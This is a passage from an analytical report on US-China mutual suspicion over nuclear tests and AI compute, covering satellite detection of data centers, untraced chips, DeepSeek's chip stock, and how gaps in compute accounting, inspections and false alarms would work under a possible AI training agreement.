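The two governments have since discussed the matter privately. Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026) says the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that American officials had asked China to answer the accusation during meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. In October CNN reported that the two governments were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities, possibly including test sites, and that China had proposed the idea. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, stresses that the talks are informal and that the two sides have agreed on nothing.

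A Chinese proposal for visits is some evidence against the suspicious reading, since a government with a secret to protect has more reason to avoid them. How strong that evidence is depends on what China would let visitors see. A tour of the surface would reveal about as little as the canister outside Moscow, but inspectors with suitable instruments can look for underground cavities and damaged rock.

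On 30 September 2026 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the charge against China. The experiment should help analysts estimate how likely a muffled explosion is to produce a signal like that of June 2020. They also need to know how often earthquakes and mining near Lop Nur produce such a signal, and the best records of those events are in China.

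## Data-center construction and unaccounted AI chips, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have no agreement limiting artificial intelligence (AI), but people in each country already treat the other's data-center construction as evidence of its aims, as American analysts did with China's missile silos. Many Americans suspect that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work. They look for signs of this in China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

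### What an outsider can observe

A large AI data center needs a large power supply. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what satellite images with 50-centimeter pixels can show: a very large main hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big circular fans. An equally large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

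Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center, but analysts can use them to check what companies say. When the federation compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official announcements, it found inconsistencies. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, so if an agreement ever required them to declare their sites, a mismatch between a declaration and an image would be only weak evidence of cheating.

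The nonprofit research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with building permits and other local records. Epoch counts and measures a site's cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power it uses, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The true cooling capacity can be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Epoch also warns that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using it, because AI companies rent capacity, sometimes under secret contracts.

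| Sign | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Roughly how much power the site can use | The kind of chips inside |
| Substations, power lines and turbines | How much power is available | How much of it reaches the chips |
| Permits and company filings | Planned size and legal owner | Whether the plan goes ahead |
| Chip sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where they are and who uses them |

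### Estimating one Chinese site

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The site has nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a tower, and colored ghosts around the fans in another image indicate that the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power available to the operating computers at 170 megawatts.

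To estimate computing capacity from power, they had to assume which chips were inside. They used estimates of Huawei's sales, assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia and the usual unit of comparison. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

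That interval would matter a great deal under an agreement. If the limit for one site were 100,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger would probably comply, but nobody could be sure from these data. A belief about China can also affect what looks like a measurement, through the assumption about chips. An analyst who thinks that China smuggles American chips in bulk might assume that the halls contain H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate, 170 MW would run about 131,000 of them. The analyst would then find the site over the limit, and might cite it as proof of smuggling. As with the correction for Soviet nuclear tests, the verdict depends on something the instruments cannot measure, though here an inspector could settle the question by looking at the chips.

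### How small a site can be seen

Horinger is easy to find because it is enormous. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied the detection of smaller sites in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that capacity usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which is unusual on a building of perhaps 2,000 square meters. At a tenth of that capacity, the equipment looks like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive outward sign.

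The 10 MW figure is based on one study, in which a computer program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. But the largest of those four drew only 3.2 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

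A method that detects every data center is still not enough if it also flags many other buildings. About 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Suppose a region has 10 data centers of this kind, all with cooling towers, and 100,000 other buildings of up to that size. About 3,000 of the other buildings would also have cooling towers, so only about one in 300 buildings with a tower would be a data center. The size and arrangement of the towers would rule out most of the 3,000, but someone would still have to check the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellite images as a first filter. Electricity records have the same weakness, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load.

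Satellites detect cooling equipment rather than compute, so the number of chips that can go undetected depends on how efficient the chips are. Horinger estimates about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, a 10 MW site holds fewer than 5,000, half of Koopmanschap and Barten's figure. As chips improve, a site of the same size will hold more compute, and an unchanged detection method will miss more of it.

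### Chips without a known owner

An analyst can start from chip production instead of looking for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips and their memory, so total production is fairly easy to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of this remainder could also be traced, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

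A million chips could seriously undermine an agreement, but the figure is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of it. "Untraced" means that researchers using public sources could not name the owner, as is usual when a small company buys a few hundred chips and has no reason to tell anyone.

To take the strongest case for suspicion, if a secret program held 1% of the world's chips, about 200,000, and none of them could be traced, the other 4.3 million untraced chips would still belong to someone else. The chance that a given untraced chip was in the program would be about 4.5%, and that figure assumes the program exists. The number of untraced chips could help to show that it exists only if it were higher than ordinary gaps in the records would explain, and nobody knows how large those gaps should be.

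An untraced chip is stronger evidence of concealment if there should be a record of it. If an agreement required sellers to register every sale, few chips would be missing for innocent reasons, and even a gap of 50,000 would need explaining, whereas today the same gap means very little.

Tracing a chip to its owner does not show what the chip is running. Finding that out takes logs and inspections inside declared sites. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, their suppliers do not publish how much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute each Chinese use would require. It put government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems at a combined 45,000 H100-equivalents, and listed them among the hardest uses to estimate. That figure is the author's guess at what he could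 not observe, though a suspicious reader might see room in that category for a secret program.

### DeepSeek's chips

The best-known argument over a chip count concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In December 2024 it reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export controls. The model was nearly as good as the best American ones, and many Americans found the number hard to believe. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s and that it could not discuss them because they were prohibited by the controls.

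The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published an estimate that was also about 50,000, but it counted every chip of the same generation, including H800s and the weaker H20s. The H800 had been legal to sell to China until late 2023, and the H20 was legal until April 2025. So the same number could describe a large breach of the controls or a mostly legal stock.

A stock of 50,000 chips was also consistent with DeepSeek's figure of 2,048, because DeepSeek had reported only the chips used for one training run. A company needs many more for experiments and for serving its users. Someone who already thought DeepSeek was lying could easily take the difference between the two numbers as proof.

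Wang treated DeepSeek's silence about its chip stock as a sign of guilt. The silence was weak evidence, because a company with illegal chips would keep quiet, but so would most AI companies, to keep such details from competitors. More direct information came out in 2026, when someone leaked a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed its computing infrastructure. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* tested his technical claims against public disclosures and supply-chain data. This is a sound way to treat such a source, because it focuses on what the company could have done with the chips it is said to have.

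Even clear evidence of banned chips in China would not show that Beijing had broken a promise, because the controls are American law and China never agreed to them. According to a March 2026 Reuters headline collected by the Hoover Institution, Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted chips. Such purchases show that there is demand for the chips and that some get past the controls. They are weaker evidence of how China would treat a limit it had accepted.

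### Data centers in the western desert

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. The documents listed models that American rules then barred from China. Remote sites and banned chips suggest to a suspicious reader that Beijing wants to hide the program.

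But China has been building in the west for several years under a public policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". The policy, which Asia Financial describes, dates from 2020, provides for eight computing hubs, and sends data from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with more land and energy. It would produce remote desert sites whether or not China also had a secret program, and a secret program would have little reason to publish tenders. The documents also recorded what companies hoped to buy, and a local company seeking approval has reason to promise the best chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell one of the models, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, so a chip that would have been contraband at a desert site one year could be a legal import the next.

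Local ambition explains much of the scale of China's data-center construction. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had about 17% of China's AI compute and planned to expand that capacity more than tenfold, although the central government had repeatedly told local officials not to overbuild. Someone who treated the sum of the provinces' plans as Beijing's plan would be making the error Jervis described, of seeing too much coordination in a rival.

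Beijing also plans to concentrate its compute. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape* describes a cluster on farmland at Wuhu, on the Yangtze, that will serve wealthy cities nearby. Its location near those cities suggests that Beijing wants to train AI models and also run them for users, though the same chips can often do both.

### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex of about 1,500 acres some 30 km southwest of Beijing (summarized in AsiaNews, 2025). Some sources called it "Beijing Military City". Major construction began in mid-2024 with deep holes that military experts thought were for hardened bunkers.

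The intelligence veterans the newspaper quoted thought it was a wartime command center. One former senior US official said that its size and partly buried construction suggested a replacement for the Cold War command center in the Western Hills, according to the text copied to the forum thread *Beijing Military City*. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* reported that Dennis Wilder, who once ran the CIA's analysis of China, said that "if confirmed" the bunker would signal that Beijing wanted an advanced ability to fight a nuclear war. The building alone does not support his inference about Chinese aims, because a government that feared an American first strike would want the same bunker, just as it would want more missile silos.

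Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, accepted in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the site was probably a command center but suggested that it might also hide a giant AI data center. He pointed out that the site has far more room than one of Meta's largest planned campuses, could expand, and has a lake nearby for cooling. Its military purpose would explain the heavy security. He added that AI training works best on a single campus, because chips must constantly exchange data and long distances slow that exchange.

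These points show that the site could hold a data center, but they barely raise the probability that it does. A command center ten times the size of the Pentagon would also be guarded and partly underground, and the lake was there before construction began. The argument about training explains why a government would want one big campus, but it applies equally to any other large site in China, including those that Huawei is building openly.

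Webster acknowledged the weakness of his case, writing that there was "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at the site, based on what he called a preliminary, non-specialist review. He added that if the Communist Party were committed to a covert program, it would try to conceal the evidence. That is a fair reason not to be much reassured by the lack of evidence, and Webster did not repeat Team B's mistake of treating missing evidence as a sign of guilt.

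Chip production is a better guide here than photographs. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the compute of Horinger, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To match it, Beijing would need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Imported Nvidia chips could make up part of the difference, but a hidden campus that size would have left nearly every other Chinese buyer short of chips. A campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 132,000 910Cs, or 15% of those sold. Sales figures can't rule that out, but it would be less than a tenth of the size of Colossus 2 and a poor basis for a rapid, secret attempt to overtake the United States.

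The scale of power and cooling would best distinguish a data center from a command center. A modern bunker needs both and would have its own computers, so finding a few servers would prove nothing. But 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW around the clock, and a headquarters has no obvious reason to need as much. New power lines and cooling equipment on that scale would therefore be strong evidence for Webster's suggestion. Surveys that detect underground construction would help less, since Scher and Thiergart note that such surveys may not be able to tell data centers from anything else underground.

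Builders usually install the chips last, so an observer in 2025 had little reason to expect signs of computing at a site where crews had been digging for a year. If the complex is finished and there is still no sign of a large power supply, that will be much stronger evidence against Webster's suggestion. Someone who takes the suggestion seriously could say now how much power would confirm it and by what date the absence of that power would count against it.

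### What Americans believe about China's aims

The US government describes AI as a contest. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. Analysts outside government disagree over whether China is competing for the same goal.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority of the Communist Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. The think tank cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, a 2018 Politburo session, and an AGI research institute that opened in 2020 with money from the Beijing city government and support from the science ministry. It says Beijing is combining AGI with the spread of AI through the economy in a "single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power".

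The documents show that parts of the Chinese state want AGI. They are weaker evidence of urgency, because Chinese plans give many technologies high priority. The military is also interested in AGI. In January 2025 its newspaper published a full page on AGI and war, which *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (2026) presents as an underused source on Chinese thinking. But any competent military would study the subject, whether its government was racing to build AGI or only worried that someone else was.

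In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (August 2025), Webster himself doubted that China was sprinting. He found little public evidence that the Chinese state regarded an AGI breakthrough as a threat requiring extreme measures. China was building fewer AI data centers than the United States, and many of China's were reportedly unused. Its policymakers seemed more concerned with getting AI into factories and offices. He also thought the party might see AGI as politically dangerous. State media describe the same focus on practical use, at least in public. Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) presents a new cluster of 100,000 AI chips as support for using AI across industries.

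China's chip shortage, which is often part of this argument, is mainly evidence of China's capability rather than its intent. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output that year would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Under those conditions, China would have small data centers whether or not its government wanted to race. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported in January that Chinese executives were making modest forecasts, but these too may describe a real constraint without showing what the executives would do in its absence.

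How a government allocates scarce chips reveals more about its intent. A state set on reaching AGI first would probably take chips from provincial projects and give them to its best laboratories. Idle data centers in remote provinces are fairly good evidence that Beijing was not doing this very effectively in 2025, though it might have been trying.

*Wuhan's AI Development*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, complicates even that test. It describes Chinese projects that pursue general AI by exposing systems to real-world problems in a city, a route that may depend less on giant training clusters. If so, the size of China's data centers, whether small or large, is weak evidence of whether it wants AGI. Someone who cites Horinger as a sign of the race but dismisses idle desert sites because China has another route holds a theory that no evidence about data centers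 could disprove.

The public evidence best supports the view that China wants AGI and is building compute quickly, but has not made the all-out effort that many American accounts of a race assume. That evidence does not rule out a small secret program.

### What American conduct looks like from China

Chinese observers could also find many reasons to suspect US intentions. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In January 2025 Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank at the White House as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. That July the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers, including Savannah River in South Carolina, which supplies tritium for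 nuclear warheads. In November an executive order compared a new program for AI in science to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

A Chinese analyst reasoning as Webster did could read a lot into Savannah River, a guarded nuclear site where the government openly wants AI data centers. The ordinary explanations are that the commission only gives advice, the money for Stargate was private, and the federal sites already had land and power connections. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that each year of delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, so a company would build as fast as possible even without a rival in China. Americans find these explanations obvious because they know their own system, but they seldom consider similar explanations for Chinese builders, who also have customers and local subsidies.

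Chinese leaders' private conclusions are mostly unknown, but their public statements show distrust. Chinese officials describe the export controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Days later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking devices in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. The lawmakers wanted tracking devices to find out whether chips had been smuggled, but the regulator saw a possible means of spying in a type of device that a future agreement might depend on.

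Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to change relative progress so that democracies stay ahead, not to speed up construction overall. They fear authoritarian governments would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. From Beijing, however, this policy is hard to distinguish from containment. The United States already has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, according to Tom's Hardware, yet *The Compute Coalition* describes China as "mobilizing to close the gap". As Washington and Moscow once did, each side describes the purpose of its own construction and the effect of its rival's.

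Webster's August 2025 article gives a small example of how such readings could reinforce each other. He suggested that the United States might prepare the ground for an enormous government-scale campus for AGI, something he said China "may be considering" for Beijing Military City. If Washington built one, it would be acting partly on the possibility of a Chinese campus that nobody had seen, and Chinese analysts would then have a real American campus to worry about.

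## Unexplained compute use under a future AI agreement

Satellites and sales records can help find a data center, but they do not show what its chips are doing. If the United States and China agreed to declare or limit their largest AI training runs, each would have to judge the other partly from records of chip use, and even honest operators' records would sometimes contain discrepancies.

### Talks in late 2026

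At the White House in September 2026, President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

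Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not start major military operations without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The pledge would be very hard to verify, since a strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that nobody approved. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

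The incident channel could become a place to ask privately about ambiguous acts, like the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT. But there are no limits on AI development yet to ask about. AI companies have no shared limits either, although OpenAI's leaders proposed some on 30 November.

### Daley's reference case

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement in enough detail to show where disputes would arise. The United States and China would each have to announce in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covered. A run above that threshold would be illegal unless its operator had declared it and monitors could follow it.

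AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would have to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would compare those records with chip inventories and other evidence. It would ask for access to a site when something seemed wrong. The parties would decide beforehand what counted as a significant breach and what its consequences would be.

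Such an agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks rivals might want this if both expected to keep developing AI and neither expected a small lead to last. A government that thought its lead could become permanent would have little reason to give notice. The same belief would make a secret training run more tempting, so an observer's prior estimate of how likely one is should depend partly on how decisive she thinks the rival expects AI to be.

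### What a discrepancy would look like

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the basic check, called compute accounting. The operator lists what its chips did, the verifier tests parts of the list, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

An imaginary site with 100,000 H100-equivalents reports on 30 days of work. Its chips had 72 million hours available (100,000 chips × 720 hours). The operator declares 45 million hours for a monitored training run, 15 million for serving users, and 4.8 million for maintenance and idle time. That leaves 7.2 million hours, or 10%, unexplained.

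An H100 in training might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the missing hours could amount to about 10²⁵ operations. That would be just enough to hide an illegal run if the agreement's threshold were 10²⁵. If the threshold were 10²⁶, hiding a run would take similar gaps at ten such sites or in ten successive months.

A site could innocently fail to account for 10% of its computing in several ways. Large training runs often fail. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 a month. After each one, the operator has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Operators also abandon whole runs that are going badly. A company that reported only the computing behind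 its finished model would therefore declare fewer chip-hours than it had used.

The verifier can also re-run part of a declared job on separate chips and check that the result is the same. Hardware faults are a much worse excuse for a mismatch here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, cites two studies of memory errors that could change a result without being detected. The higher estimate is about 30 errors per billion hours of device operation, or roughly two a month across the imaginary site. Repeated mismatches would therefore need another explanation.

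Rounding is a more plausible innocent explanation for a mismatch. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the order can affect the result. Suppose a chip stores whole numbers only up to 127 and records anything higher as 127. If it works out 127 + 50 − 50 from left to right, it gets 127 and then 77. If it cancels the 50s first, it gets 127. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly, and think operators could remove each with fairly simple changes. If an agreement required those changes, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence of cheating, because honest operators would rarely produce one.

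A verifier who distrusts the operator's logs could estimate chip use from power meters. But power use depends on what the chips are doing as well as how many are running. A 5% error at this site would amount to 3.6 million chip-hours, or half the gap. The same error would probably recur every month and at every site with the same equipment, so ten such gaps would not be ten independent pieces of evidence. Measurements of ten Soviet explosions that relied on one faulty correction were not independent either.

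Serving users causes a different problem, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data, and a verifier can't re-run a job without its inputs. Baker and colleagues consider letting customers with small amounts of data vouch for their own use. They admit this would be imprecise, since such customers might not notice if the company ran a somewhat smaller model than it claimed and used the freed compute for something else.

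Permitted secret government work is the hardest innocent explanation to check. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve ordinary research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. If the agreement allows secret work below the threshold, honest and cheating governments will both refuse to explain some of their chip-hours.

A cheating government also has more reason than an honest one to make its records balance, for instance by filling the gap with fake computing jobs. If most cheats could do this, a gap would suggest carelessness rather than cheating, and its likelihood ratio could fall below 1. The value of a gap as evidence therefore depends on how hard the records are to fake.

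Other disputes would be about the rules. Daley asks how an agreement should count the compute used in a training run that several companies or countries share. Developers also increasingly use existing models to write training data for new ones. It is legally unclear whether that work counts toward the threshold, and better meters would not help resolve this.

### An illustrative gap and two observers

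Suppose an unexplained gap of this size appears in 60% of cases where a site is cheating and 10% of cases where it is complying. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has the experience to estimate them. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6. A trusting observer who starts with a 2% probability that the site is cheating moves to 11% (2/98 × 6 gives odds of about 0.12). A suspicious observer who starts at 30% moves to 72% (30/70 × 6 gives odds of about 2.6).

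Both observers think an inspection is worth requesting if the probability of a violation is at least 10%, and that sabotage is worthwhile only if it is at least 90%. By the threshold formula, they consider missing a violation nine times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, and attacking a compliant site nine times as bad as missing a violation. Both therefore request an inspection and neither attacks, even though one thinks the site is probably complying and the other thinks it is probably violating the agreement.

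The table adds the effect of an inspection that finds nothing, assuming that inspectors never report a violation at an honest site:

| | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gap | 2% | 30% |
| After the gap | 11% | 72% |
| After a clean inspection that would catch 80% of violations | 2.4% | 34% |
| After a clean inspection that would catch 95% of violations | 0.6% | 11% |

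With the 80% inspection, both observers end up slightly more suspicious than they were before the gap appeared, because the gap multiplied their odds by 6 and the clean inspection divided them by only 5. The trusting observer is satisfied, but the suspicious one is still above 10% and wants another inspection. A second clean result would bring her to 9%, but only if it was independent of the first. Inspectors who check the same logs with the same tools tend to miss the same things.

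The agreement between the two observers also depends on the numbers assumed. If compliant sites produced such gaps 12% of the time, the trusting observer would put the chance of a violation at only 9% and would not ask to inspect. An observer who began above 60% would pass the threshold for sabotage on the gap alone.

The suspicious observer's 30% was already above the threshold for requesting an inspection. Even if the site's records had balanced perfectly, her estimate would have been 16%, and she would still have wanted one. A government with priors like hers would constantly ask to inspect everything, so an agreement would have to ration inspections or make requesting them burdensome. Washington and Moscow argued over such a ration in early 1963. According to Daley, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the Americans wanted seven.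 They failed to agree on a complete ban, partly because of other differences, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests.

### False alarms across hundreds of sites

A rate of one false alarm in ten honest sites becomes a problem when a country has hundreds of sites. If 300 honest sites reported every three months, about 30 would have unexplained gaps each time, or 120 a year. Suppose one of the 300 is cheating and has a 60% chance of showing a gap. About 30 honest sites would show gaps too, so the chance that any particular flagged site is the one cheating is only about 2%.

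Counting the gaps would not reveal the cheating either, because one cheating site adds half a gap on average, while the total would often vary between 20 and 40 by chance alone.

An official could easily make the mistake of applying her opinion of the whole country to each site. If she gave each of the 300 sites a 30% chance of cheating, she would expect 90 illegal projects. If she meant there was a 30% chance of one secret run somewhere, each site's prior should be about 0.1%, and a gap would raise the probability to only 0.6%. A government that treated every gap as though it were the only one could accuse its rival 30 times a quarter and think each accusation reasonable.

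Reducing false alarms would help more than arguing about intentions. If honest sites showed unexplained gaps only 1% of the time, there would be about three false alarms per quarter, and the chance that a flagged site was the one cheating would rise to about 17%. Governments would first have to learn how often honest sites produce gaps, which they could do before signing an agreement. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers, agencies and independent scientists to test monitoring systems in short cycles to see what they detect and what information they leak. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system, but he doubts there is that much time for AI.

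### Consultation, inspection and who decides

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements, including Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concentrate on how to detect a violation. Scher and Thiergart expressly leave enforcement outside their study. Baker and colleagues devote a short appendix to ambiguous findings and list responses in order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent consultative commission.
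2. It investigates the particular site, organization or employees more intensively, for example by checking a larger random sample of jobs.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the operator's code.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the operator switch off some or all of its declared clusters while the investigation continues.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a state can't commit a large violation through many ambiguous small ones.

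Each response has its own threshold, which is better than having to choose between accusing the rival and doing nothing. Asking a question has almost no downside, so even a trusting observer should do it. A pause is much more expensive. At $2 an hour for an H100, a price Baker and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper, switching off 100,000 chips would waste $4.8 million a day. A pause would also stop a run only if it used declared chips.

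Partial penalties are harder to justify. Under the deterrence model, a rival will keep probing if nobody punishes doubtful acts, and partial penalties are meant to prevent that. But a country with 300 compliant sites would have about 30 unexplained gaps each quarter and might be penalized for all of them. It would be fairer to penalize only gaps well above a rate that both sides had agreed was normal.

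Some of the evidence would come from people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs and interviews, and list who would know about each kind of violation, from engineers and senior officials to suppliers of chips and electricity. An employee can sometimes explain why the hours are missing, which can't be learned from a power meter. But rewards for whistleblowers could attract false charges, so they suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the story.

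None of this determines who judges the evidence. Baker and colleagues mostly write of "the Verifier" as though it were one party with one opinion, though they recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Existing treaties show how much the voting rule matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single member can demand a challenge inspection of another's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need 30 of the 51 votes on the council, so doubtful governments could block it by withholding their votes. Although inspections are easier to obtain under the chemical weapons rule, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection by 2025.

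In Daley's two-party agreement, neither government could outvote the other. The secretariat could report that hours were missing, but Washington and Beijing would each reach its own verdict, as Washington and Moscow did in the Standing Consultative Commission. The two sides could keep beliefs about intent out of the decision to inspect by agreeing that any gap above a fixed size would trigger an inspection automatically. A rival would probably learn to stay just below that size, as Graybeal expected the Soviets to do with every rule. But an automatic inspection would be much less provocative than one that a government had to demand by saying its rival was probably cheating.

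*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025, proposes a more ambitious agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training as well as monitor it. The agreement includes challenge inspections and, in serious cases, allows members to take forceful action against a state if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The two observers would disagree about whether the evidence was credible. The suspicious one might think 72% was enough, while the trusting one would certainly not think 11% was.

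### Access and secrets

Daley warns that each added measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. If so, the steps in Baker and colleagues' list that would best resolve doubt would also reveal the most. To check a training run, a monitor might examine chip inventories, network traffic and the training job itself. It could then learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable process. Improvements in analysis tools increase this risk, because a rival could store reports that look harmless now and extract secrets from them later.

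Daley's central claim is that verification problems like these reinforce one another. A government that fears spying limits access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement on the other side use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six limited tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

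Baker and colleagues similarly suggest an automated test that, at a minimum, would return only yes or no and reveal almost nothing else. Letting the test report a few kilobytes of data might settle an ambiguous case, but it could also leak an algorithm.

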